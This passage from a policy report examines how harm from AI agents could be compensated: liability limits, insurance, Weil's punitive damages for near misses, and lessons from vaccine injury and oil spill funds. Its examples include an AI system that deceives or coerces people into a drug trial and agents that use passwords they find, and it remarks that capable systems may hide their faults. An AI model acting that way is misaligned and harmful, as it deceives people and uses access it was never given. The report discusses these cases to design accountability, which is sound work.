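In the example so far, everyone knows who caused the accident. Suppose instead that the $50 billion is spread over millions of small losses, and that victims trace only a tenth of it to the developer. Even a developer with unlimited assets would then save only $50 million by doing the safety work.

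Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating the "disappearing defendant", whom victims often cannot trace, from the judgment-proof one, who has too little money to pay. Earlier writers often treated these as the same problem, but they need different remedies. If victims can trace only one loss in ten to a developer, a court can multiply the damages by ten, and the developer again expects to pay for all the harm it does. But a developer that cannot pay $50 billion has no more reason to be careful if the bill rises to $500 billion.

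Both problems weaken the case for relying on liability alone. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares liability with direct regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run. AI developers probably know more about their own models than any regulator does, which favours liability. But some could not pay for a serious accident, and victims would never trace many of the smaller harms to their source, which favours regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator that knew about the safety work could order the $2 billion developer to do it, but the order would not make the developer pay for the harm that remained.

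Competition can discourage safety work even when a developer can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the work costs $100 million and would save the developer $500 million, but would also delay a new model by three months and lose the developer $1 billion of business to a rival. The developer would give up $1.1 billion to save $500 million, so even an insurance premium that perfectly reflected its risk would not persuade it to do the work. Most of the $1 billion is not a loss to society, because the rival earns it instead.

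*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that accurate premiums alone cannot correct this. Insurers can do more by setting a minimum standard and refusing to cover anyone who falls below it. If every developer needed cover to operate, none could gain an advantage by skipping safety work. But insurers would have to enforce the standard while competing for customers, and some have underpriced risks to win business.

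Managers may also care less about a rare accident than the company's owners would want them to. If the chance of an accident is 2% a year, an executive who stays for five years has only about a one in ten chance of being there when it happens, but the $100 million comes out of this year's profits. A risk-based premium helps because it puts the cost of the risk into this year's accounts too.

Mandatory insurance can also correct a developer's overconfidence. A company that puts the chance of the accident at 0.02% instead of 2% will think the safety work saves at most $5 million, however much money it has. In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time did not believe that AI threatened human survival. Weil proposes requiring insurance so that the developer also has to convince an insurer, whose business depends on not underestimating risk.

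### Punitive damages for near misses

Developers can buy only a limited amount of insurance. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies were around $10 billion, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most that one company can get by combining policies at about $20 billion. The developer in the example therefore could not buy its $50 billion policy. With a risk-based policy for $20 billion, doing the safety work would save it $200 million in premiums, plus $20 million on its own assets. It would therefore do the work for $100 million but not for $300 million, even though society would still benefit overall at the higher cost.

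The gap widens for larger disasters. In an essay in Noema, Weil imagines a system that kills a million people. Any award would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care if the harm got even worse. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot adequately deal with very large harms. In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees that existing law falls short but thinks a change in doctrine could solve the problem.

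In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. He would award punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of something far worse. His main example is a system that runs a trial of a risky drug, cannot find enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will harm people to reach its goal, and its developer could not have been sure that the first sign of this would be so mild. The Hugging Face break-in looks like another candidate for punitive damages.

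*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the punitive damages S owed to one victim:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system. CP is this victim's loss, and CT is the total expected harm that the company could pay for. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, N. EP is 1 if halving the risk of the injury would also halve N. EA is the average of the same measure across all the harm in CT.

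Suppose the $50 billion accident is wholly uninsurable, so N is $1 billion a year. The same fault, the agents' habit of using any password they find, also causes $10 million a year in smaller losses, including the flour mill's $40,000. If the mill has a valid claim and EP equals EA, it receives 0.4% of N, or $4 million, on top of its $40,000. These extra payments total $1 billion across all the victims. The safety work would halve N and save the developer $500 million, the same saving as under the full risk-based premium.

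Developers might try to eliminate the small incidents and leave the large danger in place. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this problem and says the formula should put heavy weight on the link between the small incidents and the large danger. The formula does give some protection, because if a developer halved the smaller losses without changing N, each remaining victim would receive twice as much and the total would stay at $1 billion. But if the developer eliminated the smaller losses entirely, nobody could sue, and it would pay nothing for the danger that remained.

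A related objection is that warning incidents may be rare. If one occurred only every ten years, the award would have to be $10 billion for the developer to expect to pay an average of $1 billion a year. The developer has only $2 billion, so it would again be judgment-proof. Insurance might not pay the rest, since some states, including California and New York, generally do not allow it to cover punitive damages. Weil told AXRP that the scheme depends on a high probability of at least one incident before a catastrophe, and that dangers without such warnings would call for other policies. This seems to me the most serious limit on the proposal, because the most capable systems may also be the best at hiding their faults.

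Estimating N would be hard, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about catastrophic risk. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to do so, with experts for each side arguing over the results in court. He thinks juries can make large errors without distorting the incentive, as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the payment they expect on average. He adds that a regulator would have to estimate the risk too.

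Trout is less optimistic. He argues that near misses linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to identify, that courts' estimates will be erratic, and that developers may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. He would have the government charge a fee before each large training run, without waiting for a near miss or a lawsuit. The fee would be based on a regular survey of experts, who would be paid for honest and informative answers. But Trout also recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training. Unless it also fell when a developer took more precautions, it would have the same fault he finds in the nuclear fees.

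Weil's proposal also faces a legal obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which injurers escape paying, but courts have not adopted that view. Weil does not expect courts to accept his proposal either, but a state legislature could drop the malice requirement. He thinks a clear warning to developers in the statute might also answer some of the constitutional objections.

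## What have vaccine injury schemes achieved?

Since 1988 the United States has run a no-fault fund for people injured by vaccines. Manufacturers finance it through a flat tax, and in exchange the law protects them from most lawsuits. Few other schemes offer such a long record of what happens to victims and to safety when a fund largely replaces liability.

### Why Congress created the fund

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many American parents came to fear that DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, could cause permanent brain damage. Sensationalised television programmes fed the alarm, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by a health policy research organisation. Families filed only nine lawsuits against DTP's manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year.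 Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

Many of those lawsuits were probably over injuries the vaccine had not caused. DTP did cause fevers and some brief seizures, but later research found little evidence that it caused lasting brain damage and traced a number of the supposed cases to a genetic form of epilepsy. The lawsuits raised prices and drove companies away, and companies learned little from them about how to make a safer vaccine.

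Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which set up the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress hoped to keep manufacturers in the market and to pay families with less conflict than they faced in court.

### How a claim works

If a nurse gives a woman a flu shot too high in the arm and injures her shoulder joint, the programme that would pay her is run by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency. The money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose of $0.75 for each disease it prevents (HRSA, 2025). The tax is therefore $0.75 on a flu shot and $2.25 on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella.

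The programme covers a vaccine only if the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress taxes it, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adds it to the official list. Adults who receive a covered vaccine can claim too.

The woman files a petition against the government in the US Court of Federal Claims, so she does not have to sue the manufacturer or the nurse. She generally has three years from her first symptom to file, and the injury must usually have lasted more than six months.

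A claimant's case depends heavily on the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 14 kinds of injury, the vaccines linked to each and how soon the symptoms must appear. For example, it includes shoulder injuries for 15 of the 16 covered vaccine types, if the pain starts within 48 hours. If the claimant's medical records match an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury, and the government can defeat the claim only by proving that something else did. For an injury outside the table, the claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, often with the help of a medical expert. Claimants never have to prove that anyone was careless.

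A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides the claim. An award covers medical costs and lost earnings with no overall limit, but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also $250,000. Congress set both figures in the 1980s and has never raised them, although prices have nearly tripled since.

The fund normally pays the woman's lawyer a reasonable fee whether she wins or loses, and the lawyer may not take a share of her award. She can appeal the result, or reject it and sue in an ordinary court, but the 1986 Act blocks most claims she could bring there against the manufacturer.

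### What the fund has paid

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts 30,096 petitions up to 1 August 2026. The programme had decided 26,670 of them and compensated 13,310, almost half. Those decisions include more than 4,300 dismissals in the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, when the programme cleared a backlog of claims that vaccines had caused autism, having found no credible evidence that they do. In the 2025 fiscal year, it compensated 80% of the claims it decided. KFF suggests that additions to the Vaccine Injury Table explain part of the rise, particularly shoulder injuries, which HHS added in 2017.

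About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that a vaccine caused the injury, so an award is not proof that one did. Awards are rare even when these settlements are counted. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines between 2006 and 2024, and the programme has compensated 11,050 of the petitions filed in those years. That is nearly two awards per million doses, although HRSA rounds the figure to one.

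The fund has paid out $5.67 billion, including about $650 million to lawyers. The average award fell from about $926,000 in 2000 to $138,000 in 2025, because a sore shoulder costs far less than a lifetime of nursing care. Lawyers' share of the payments rose from 4% to 31% over the same period, probably because a small claim can take nearly as much legal work as a large one.

A decision takes two to three years on average, and about 3,400 petitions are waiting. There are too few people to decide claims because the law allows only eight special masters. More money alone would not shorten the queue, since the trust fund held $4.66 billion at the end of September 2025, enough for almost 15 years at that year's rate of spending, and earned more from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million). A bill introduced in Congress in 2022–2023 would have added special masters and raised the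 limits on awards, but it did not advance.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the programme a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" and promised to overhaul it. KFF points out that he gave no evidence. Kennedy wants the programme to cover more injuries, including autism, and advocates linked to him have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions. Adding a common condition that vaccines do not cause could bankrupt the fund, since fewer than 4,700 awards of $1 million each would empty it.

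The table had not changed by October 2026, when The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reported that it listed 14 injuries and 16 vaccine types. Kennedy can amend it, but he must first consult an expert commission and allow 180 days for public comment.

He may have more influence through the CDC's recommendations. In January 2026 the agency stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those against flu and rotavirus, and in March a federal court blocked key parts of the change. In August, HHS's *Request for Information* (2026) asked the public whether the government should sort its recommendations into categories, and what legal consequences each should have. Because the programme covers vaccines recommended for routine use, a new category could affect who can claim and which manufacturers have legal protection. Flu vaccine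 accounts for three-quarters of the compensated petitions filed since 2006.

In October HHS opened a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries. Jake Scott, a physician, argues in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that both measures will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not more people are hurt, because nobody checks what caused the injuries.

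### The separate programme for Covid-19 vaccines

Someone injured by a Covid-19 vaccine has to use a different scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in a 2005 law for emergencies such as a pandemic or a bioterrorist attack, when companies might refuse to supply a new vaccine for fear of lawsuits. While an emergency declaration under that law is in force, the programme is the only remedy for injuries from the products it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023). The one significant exception is for wilful misconduct. The law will cover Covid-19 vaccines until the end of 2029.

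| | Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | Countermeasures programme, Covid-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Annual budget from Congress |
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeal to the courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Table of presumed injuries | Yes | None for Covid-19 |
| Time limit | Usually three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the vaccine or treatment |
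| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid, win or lose | Not paid |
| Decided claims found eligible | 80% in fiscal year 2025 | 1.5% up to June 2026 |

By 1 June 2026 the programme had received 14,152 claims over Covid-19 vaccines and treatments and decided 7,407. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the programme had found 109 claims eligible for compensation and paid 60.

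The programme made 76% of its denials for procedural reasons, turning down 2,944 claims because the medical records never arrived and 2,633 because the claims missed the deadline. Claimants have to get the records to the programme themselves, since HRSA will not contact their doctors. Of the claims decided on the medical evidence, about 7% succeeded.

That is still a very low rate, and the standard of proof must explain some of it. There is no injury table for Covid-19 vaccines, so HRSA's *CICP Fact Sheet* requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical, and scientific evidence" that the injury was a direct result of the product. Falling ill soon after the injection is not enough. Evidence of that quality may not exist for a new vaccine. The two programmes also receive different claims, so some people this programme rejected would have lost in the older one too.

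The programme was also far too small to handle a pandemic's claims. GAO's *COVID-19*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that it had decided only a quarter of all its claims by June 2024. Awards are usually modest. Of the 81 that KFF counted, including some for older vaccines, 60 were for less than $10,000, although one claimant received $5.9 million for a severe clotting disorder.

### Has legal protection made vaccines less safe?

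Like any flat levy, the vaccine tax gives a manufacturer no reason to make a safer product. It also doesn't apply to everyone who causes injuries. A nurse can injure a patient's shoulder by injecting in the wrong place, but neither nurses nor clinics pay into the fund. The 1986 Act lets the fund recover money from whoever is liable for an injury it has compensated, but only by taking over the victim's own legal claims, most of which the Act has removed.

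In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court decided how far the protection goes. Hannah Bruesewitz received Lederle's DTP vaccine as a baby in 1992, began having seizures within a day and developed a lasting seizure disorder. HHS removed that disorder from the table shortly before her parents filed their petition, and a special master rejected the claim. Her parents then sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that the company should have switched to a safer design.

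They lost by six votes to two. The Act protects manufacturers from paying for "unavoidable" side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, interpreted this as taking the vaccine's design as given, so nobody can win damages by showing that a better design was possible. Victims can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning, although a manufacturer that followed federal rules on warnings has a strong defence.

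Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that nobody would now make manufacturers keep up with scientific advances. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell but does not require the best design available. Scalia replied that Congress had left improvements to federal agencies and research programmes rather than juries. The FDA can also revoke a licence.

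Some vaccines have become safer since the protection began. In the 1990s the United States replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with one that causes fewer fevers and seizures. In 2000 it replaced the oral polio vaccine, which paralysed a few people each year, with an injected one that cannot cause polio. Federal recommendations drove both changes.

Japan adopted the newer type of whooping cough vaccine in 1981, a decade or more before the United States, and Sotomayor's supporters could cite this in her defense. But American manufacturers did not switch in the 1980s even though they were open to lawsuits for most of the decade. The newer vaccine's protection also fades sooner, so a jury asked to choose the better design would have had to weigh fewer side effects against more whooping cough.

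Surveillance can work faster than lawsuits or premiums. Doctors, patients and families can report suspected injuries to a national database without having to show that a vaccine caused them. In July 1999 the CDC published 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants who had received RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, and recommended postponing further doses. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants confirmed the risk, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine that October. Wyeth lost the whole market for a new product within months, a heavy penalty that did not depend on anyone winning a lawsuit. The companies that developed the next two rotavirus vaccines each tested theirs on more than 60,000 infants, largely to rule out the same problem.

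This evidence does not rule out that lawsuits might have made vaccines safer. The liability shield covered every manufacturer at once, and the national reporting database started only two years later, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The evidence does suggest that a product can have a good safety record under a flat tax and a liability shield when a strong regulator controls it.

### What carries over to AI agents

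The contrast between the two American programmes is useful for any fund that might pay the flour mill. Both are no-fault schemes, but one now compensates most of its claimants and the other almost none, mainly because of differences in deadlines, paperwork, legal help and standards of proof. With a table of presumed injuries, the mill could avoid arguing about how the agent's model works. The older programme also offers a precedent for compensating third parties, because it covers people who caught polio from someone who had received the oral vaccine.

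The delays and legal costs of vaccine injury schemes would be harder to accept for harms caused by AI agents. A small business might not survive a wait of two or three years for $40,000, and a person who lost a place in a fitness class would not file a petition in federal court.

Vaccine injuries also fall into types that doctors can define, and the same vaccine can stay in use for decades. HHS last made a major revision to the table in 2017. AI developers update their models several times a year, and a new version may cause a new kind of harm. A fund that took years to recognise each new kind would leave many of the first victims unpaid, much as the countermeasures programme has done with Covid-19 claims.

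Congress protected vaccine manufacturers because it wanted nearly every child vaccinated and the supply was at risk. Vaccination also protects people who are not vaccinated, which is a good reason for the public to share its costs. Some AI agents may bring wide benefits too, but lawsuits are not driving developers out of the market, so a government has much less reason to offer them protection from lawsuits in return for a levy.

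Vaccines and AI agents differ most in what happens before release. A vaccine manufacturer must run clinical trials and obtain a licence, and the CDC then watches for injuries across millions of doses. No American agency has to approve an AI agent before people use it, and no national system collects reports from those it harms. If Congress gave developers the vaccine manufacturers' flat levy and legal protection today, a developer whose agents used stolen passwords would face neither a lawsuit from the mill nor a regulator able to withdraw its licence.

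## What have oil spill funds achieved?

When a tanker spills oil, most of those who lose money have never dealt with the ship's owner. They include fishermen, hotel keepers and the governments that clean the beaches. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 provides for their compensation in the United States, while 123 other countries belong to an international scheme. Both schemes keep the shipowner liable and use a fund to cover what the owner does not pay, whereas the vaccine fund largely replaced the manufacturers' liability.

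### The American law

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Thousands of fishermen and other residents sued Exxon. A jury awarded them $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, but Exxon appealed, and in 2008 the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million. Congress had already passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

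The Act makes a ship's owner and operator strictly liable for clean-up costs and other listed losses, with narrow exceptions such as acts of war. Those losses include lost profits, even for people whose property the oil never touched. For example, a fisherman can claim for the catch he lost, even though he does not own the fish in the sea. A similar rule for AI agents would remove the flour mill's main legal problem, which is that it lost only sales.

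In return, the Act caps what the owner owes. Under a Coast Guard rule that took effect in March 2023, the cap for a large double-hulled tanker is $2,500 per gross ton (a measure of the ship's internal volume) or about $21.5 million, whichever is higher. A tanker of 60,000 gross tons therefore has a cap of $150 million. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* explains that the caps must rise with inflation to keep their deterrent effect.

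The owner loses the cap if its staff or contractors caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the clean-up.

Before a large ship may operate in American waters, its owner must prove that it could pay up to the ship's liability cap, usually by showing insurance. According to Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*, an owner with several ships need only prove that it could pay for the one with the highest cap. A company with ten tankers of 60,000 tons each would have to prove that it could pay $150 million, rather than the $1.5 billion total for all ten.

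The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the government's response to a spill and for claims that the owner has not settled. Congress financed it mainly through a tax on oil, most recently nine cents a barrel. According to an IRS notice, the tax does not apply after 31 December 2025, and Congress does not appear to have renewed it.

The fund can keep operating without the tax for some time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) puts its balance at $9.6 billion in September 2024, up from $485 million in 2006. The fund earned $362 million in interest in the 2024 fiscal year, more than it has recently spent in a year. It can spend up to $1.5 billion on a single spill.

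The oil tax had a flat rate, like the vaccine tax, and left some sources of risk untaxed. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the tax did not apply to crude from oil sands, although the fund also pays to clean up spills of that oil.

Suppose a tanker spill closes a shrimping ground and a boat owner loses $40,000. She first sends her claim, with tax returns and records of past catches, to the shipowner or its insurer. If they refuse, or have not settled after 90 days, she can sue or take the claim to the Coast Guard office that runs the trust fund. She must show the size of her loss and that the spill caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If the office accepts the claim, the fund pays her and takes over her rights against the shipowner. The government then bills the shipowner for the $40,000 and returns whatever it recovers to the fund. If other claims have already used up the cap on the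 shipowner's liability, the fund bears the loss.

### The international layers

The United States never joined the international scheme, which covers spills of heavy, slow-to-disperse oil from tankers. According to the *Explanatory Note* (2025) from IOPC Funds, the organisation that runs the scheme's funds, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a cap that rises with the ship's size, from about $6 million for a small tanker to $119 million for the largest. Owners of tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must insure that liability, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

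If that is not enough, the 1992 Fund brings the total up to about $270 million. Thirty-four countries have also joined a Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to about $1 billion, though no spill has yet required it. (The treaties set these limits in an international unit of account, and the dollar figures use the exchange rate of March 2025.)

The table shows who would pay for a $500 million spill from a tanker of 60,000 gross tons if the owner kept its cap.

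| | United States | Country in the 1992 Fund only | Country also in the Supplementary Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and insurer | $150 million | $52 million | $52 million |
| Fund or funds | $350 million | $218 million | $448 million |
| Left unpaid | Nothing | $230 million | Nothing |

Shipowners have made two voluntary agreements to pay more than this division requires. Under the first, most owners of small tankers repay the 1992 Fund for part of what it spends on their spills, up to about $27 million. Under the second, owners promise to repay half of anything the Supplementary Fund spends, so the owner in the last column would end up paying about $167 million.

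An owner loses the international cap only if it personally meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. A careless captain or a broken safety rule is not enough. This test is much harder for claimants to meet than the American one, so an owner outside the United States can be more confident that its cap will hold.

Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea, mostly refineries, finance the 1992 Fund. Each year the fund estimates what it will need and bills them. IOPC Funds (2025) gives the latest general levy as £8 million, or about half a penny a tonne, so a refinery that received 10 million tonnes would owe about £55,000. The fund is also raising £26.5 million for three spills.

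The 1992 Fund collects money after an accident, when those who owe it may be unable to pay, but non-payment has not been a problem because the cost is small and many companies share it. According to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), contributors had paid more than 99% of everything the Fund had levied. However, a refinery cannot lower its levy by hiring safer ships.

### Two spills, with and without an insurer

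The Princess Empress, a small tanker, sank off the Philippine province of Oriental Mindoro in February 2023. The 1992 Fund and the ship's insurer opened a joint claims office. A fisher who could not work because of the oil could register a claim there, and experts would assess the loss. The fisher did not need to prove carelessness or find out whether the insurer or the fund would pay. By the end of 2025, the office had registered 40,842 claims, and 36,873 had led to a payment. The fund had paid about $41 million, nearly seven times the owner's liability cap under the treaty.

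Other victims have waited longer. The Terranova sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, and the fund did not expect to start compensating affected communities until early 2026. After a 2018 spill in Rotterdam, the courts took years to settle which treaty applied, and by the end of 2025 the fund had paid only 19 of 44 claims.

In February 2024 a barge called the Gulfstream capsized off Tobago and spilled several thousand tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still do not know who owned it. Angolan authorities later detained the tug linked to it, but the tug escaped. The 1992 Fund has nevertheless paid victims about $6.5 million, so the scheme worked well for them. But the owner has paid nothing, and the money came from oil companies that had no connection with the barge.

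More spills like this are likely, because old and poorly insured tankers now carry much of the oil under international sanctions. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports that sanctions might also stop an owner or insurer from setting up the bank accounts needed to pay its share. The 1992 Fund might then have to pay that share as well.

### Deepwater Horizon

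On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. More than 100 million gallons of oil flowed from the well over 87 days. The spill closed fishing grounds and kept tourists away from the coast.

The Oil Pollution Act made BP liable for all the clean-up costs of the Deepwater Horizon spill but capped its liability for other losses at $75 million (since raised to about $168 million). The law also required offshore operators to prove that they could pay for spills, but only up to $150 million. BP soon agreed to pay more than its cap. It would probably have lost the cap anyway, because a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent.

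In June 2010, after a meeting with President Obama, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a trust. The money came from BP and its partners in the well, not from a levy on the industry, so the trust was closer to developer-paid repair than to a compensation fund. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the government's fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, took over claims handling that August.

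Feinberg's office, the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, first made emergency payments that covered up to six months of losses. Recipients could still sue. From late November, they could take a quick final payment of $5,000 for individuals or $25,000 for businesses, with almost no further paperwork. Claimants could also document their losses and request either a larger final payment or an interim payment that covered only past losses. Anyone who accepted either kind of final payment had to sign a release giving up the right to sue BP and the other companies involved. The facility paid more than $6 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses in about 18 months, far faster than Exxon's victims got their money.

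Many claimants still complained of long delays and of different offers for similar losses. Critics of the releases argued that a fisherman with no income could hardly turn down $5,000, even if his claim was worth much more. BP was paying Feinberg's firm, and in February 2011 Judge Barbier ordered Feinberg to stop describing himself as independent of the company. An outside audit later led to another $64 million for about 7,300 claimants.

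In March 2012 BP agreed a settlement with lawyers for the remaining private claimants, and a court-supervised office replaced Feinberg's. The settlement had no overall limit. BP expected to pay $7.8 billion, but the cost eventually rose well above $10 billion. Many businesses could qualify through a formula that compared their revenue before, during and after the spill, without separately proving that the oil had caused their losses. BP soon argued that the office was paying businesses the spill had not hurt. An appeals court held BP to the settlement's terms, and in December 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

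Some claims were false. Judge Barbier brought in Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, to investigate the claims office, and Freeh also pursued claimants who had invented losses. In a separate criminal case, prosecutors accused a Texas lawyer of filing claims for thousands of people who had never hired him. A jury acquitted him but convicted others who had collected the names. Formulas and presumptions reduce the proof a claimant needs, which helps dishonest claimants as well as honest victims with poor records.

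The Congressional Research Service estimates that BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, including penalties and payments to governments. That is almost 450 times the maximum amount that the law required an offshore operator to prove it could pay. The victims were fortunate that the company was BP. If a company with $2 billion in assets had drilled the same well, most of the loss would have fallen on others. The trust fund could spend only $1 billion on a single spill at the time, so victims and taxpayers would have borne the rest.

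### Why did spills become rarer?

ITOPF, which advises shipowners and their insurers on spills, has counted tanker spills since the 1970s. Spills of more than 7 tonnes have fallen by over 90% since then (ITOPF, *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*). ITOPF (2026) recorded six such spills in 2025. The average for this decade is seven a year, slightly above the 6.3 of the 2010s, so the long decline seems to have levelled off. These figures exclude spills from pipelines and offshore platforms, including the Deepwater Horizon (Our World in Data, *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s*, 2026).

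The Oil Pollution Act cannot explain the whole decline. Worldwide, such spills fell from an average of roughly 79 a year in the 1970s to 45 in the 1980s, before the Act existed. Spills in American waters were also falling before 1990.

Even so, very large spills seem to have become less frequent in the United States soon after the Act passed. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found 18 spills of more than a million gallons between 1973 and 1990, an average of one a year, and none from 1991 to 1995. If such spills had continued independently at the old rate, the chance of five years without one would have been below 1%.

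Double hulls were not the reason, because the Act began to phase out single-hulled ships only in 1995. It required tankers to have a second hull so that a collision or grounding would be less likely to break open the cargo tanks. Higher liability and the publicity that followed the Exxon Valdez spill were both present from the start, and five years is too short a period to separate their effects.

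Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, used a longer record, from 1976 to 2004. They modelled the number of spills in American waters each year, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, the price of oil and the cost of repairing ships. To test the Act's effect, they included one variable marking the years from 1991 onward and another for the share of tankers with double hulls. Both were associated with significantly fewer spills.

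Homan and Steiner attribute the first result to liability, but the variable also reflects every other lasting change in 1991, including spill response plans and stricter inspections. The hull data are also weak because they cover the world's tankers rather than those that visited American ports, and they leave out barges, which were the source of about half of the oil spilled from vessels in American waters between 1991 and 1995.

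The evidence that double hulls work is stronger. The National Research Council calculated that they would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings and cut the volume of oil lost in such accidents by two-thirds. Since these accidents had accounted for about 70% of the oil spilled from tankers and barges, that would nearly halve the total. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) later examined accident records and found that a double hull reduced the average size of a tanker's spill by 62% and a barge's by 20%.

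Port inspections and navigation improved over the same period. European port authorities began coordinating their inspections in 1982, oil companies started sharing inspection reports on the tankers they hired in 1993, and satellite navigation spread during the 1990s. Liability may have caused some of this, since an oil company that fears a huge bill has good reason to inspect a ship before hiring it. If so, a study that treated inspections as a separate cause would underestimate the effect of liability.

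Liability can also encourage owners to shield their assets instead of preventing spills. Soon after the Act passed, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that tanker owners were looking for ways to avoid the potentially unlimited liability in many state laws. Industry officials warned that some of these methods could lead to more spills. A common method is to have a separate company own each tanker, which prevents victims from claiming against the rest of the fleet.

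The Act probably made American waters safer, first through some mix of liability and closer supervision and later through better ships. The funds themselves probably prevented few spills, because neither the American tax nor the international levy is lower for safer ships.

### Recourse against AI developers

In the earlier example of a fund with ten equal contributors, the $3 million password check was not worth buying for the developer because it barely lowered the levy. If the fund paid victims and then recovered the money from the responsible developer, the check would save the developer the full $8 million of harm it prevents, and victims would be paid just as quickly.

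A cap can remove this incentive. If the law limited recourse to $2 million a year, the developer would owe $2 million with or without the check, so adding it would save nothing. The American oil law addresses this by removing the cap for an owner that breaks a safety rule and causes a spill. If the same exception applied to AI developers and a rule required the check, a developer that left it out would owe the full $10 million. Someone would still have to write good safety rules and keep them up to date, which is harder for AI agents than for ships.

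To recover what it pays out, a fund also needs a rule that makes someone else liable for the loss. The oil trust fund can bill a shipowner for a shrimper's lost income because the Act makes the owner liable for it. If a fund paid the flour mill today and took over its negligence claim against the developer, most American courts would reject the claim.

Proof of means is easy to enforce against a tanker, which has to enter a port where officials can ask for its certificate. An AI agent can reach the mill's ordering system from anywhere, so a government would have to check elsewhere, perhaps when a developer releases a model or a company rents the computing power to run it. Some agents would escape the check, just as the Gulfstream did. A fund could still pay their victims, but the money would come from developers who had followed the rules.

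## What have data breach settlements achieved?

People whose personal data has leaked often can't show what the leak cost them or who caused it, while a shrimper harmed by an oil spill can usually show both. In the United States, they mostly get paid, if at all, through the settlement of a class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The company responsible pays, as in developer-paid repair, but a court has to approve the terms.

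### The Equifax breach

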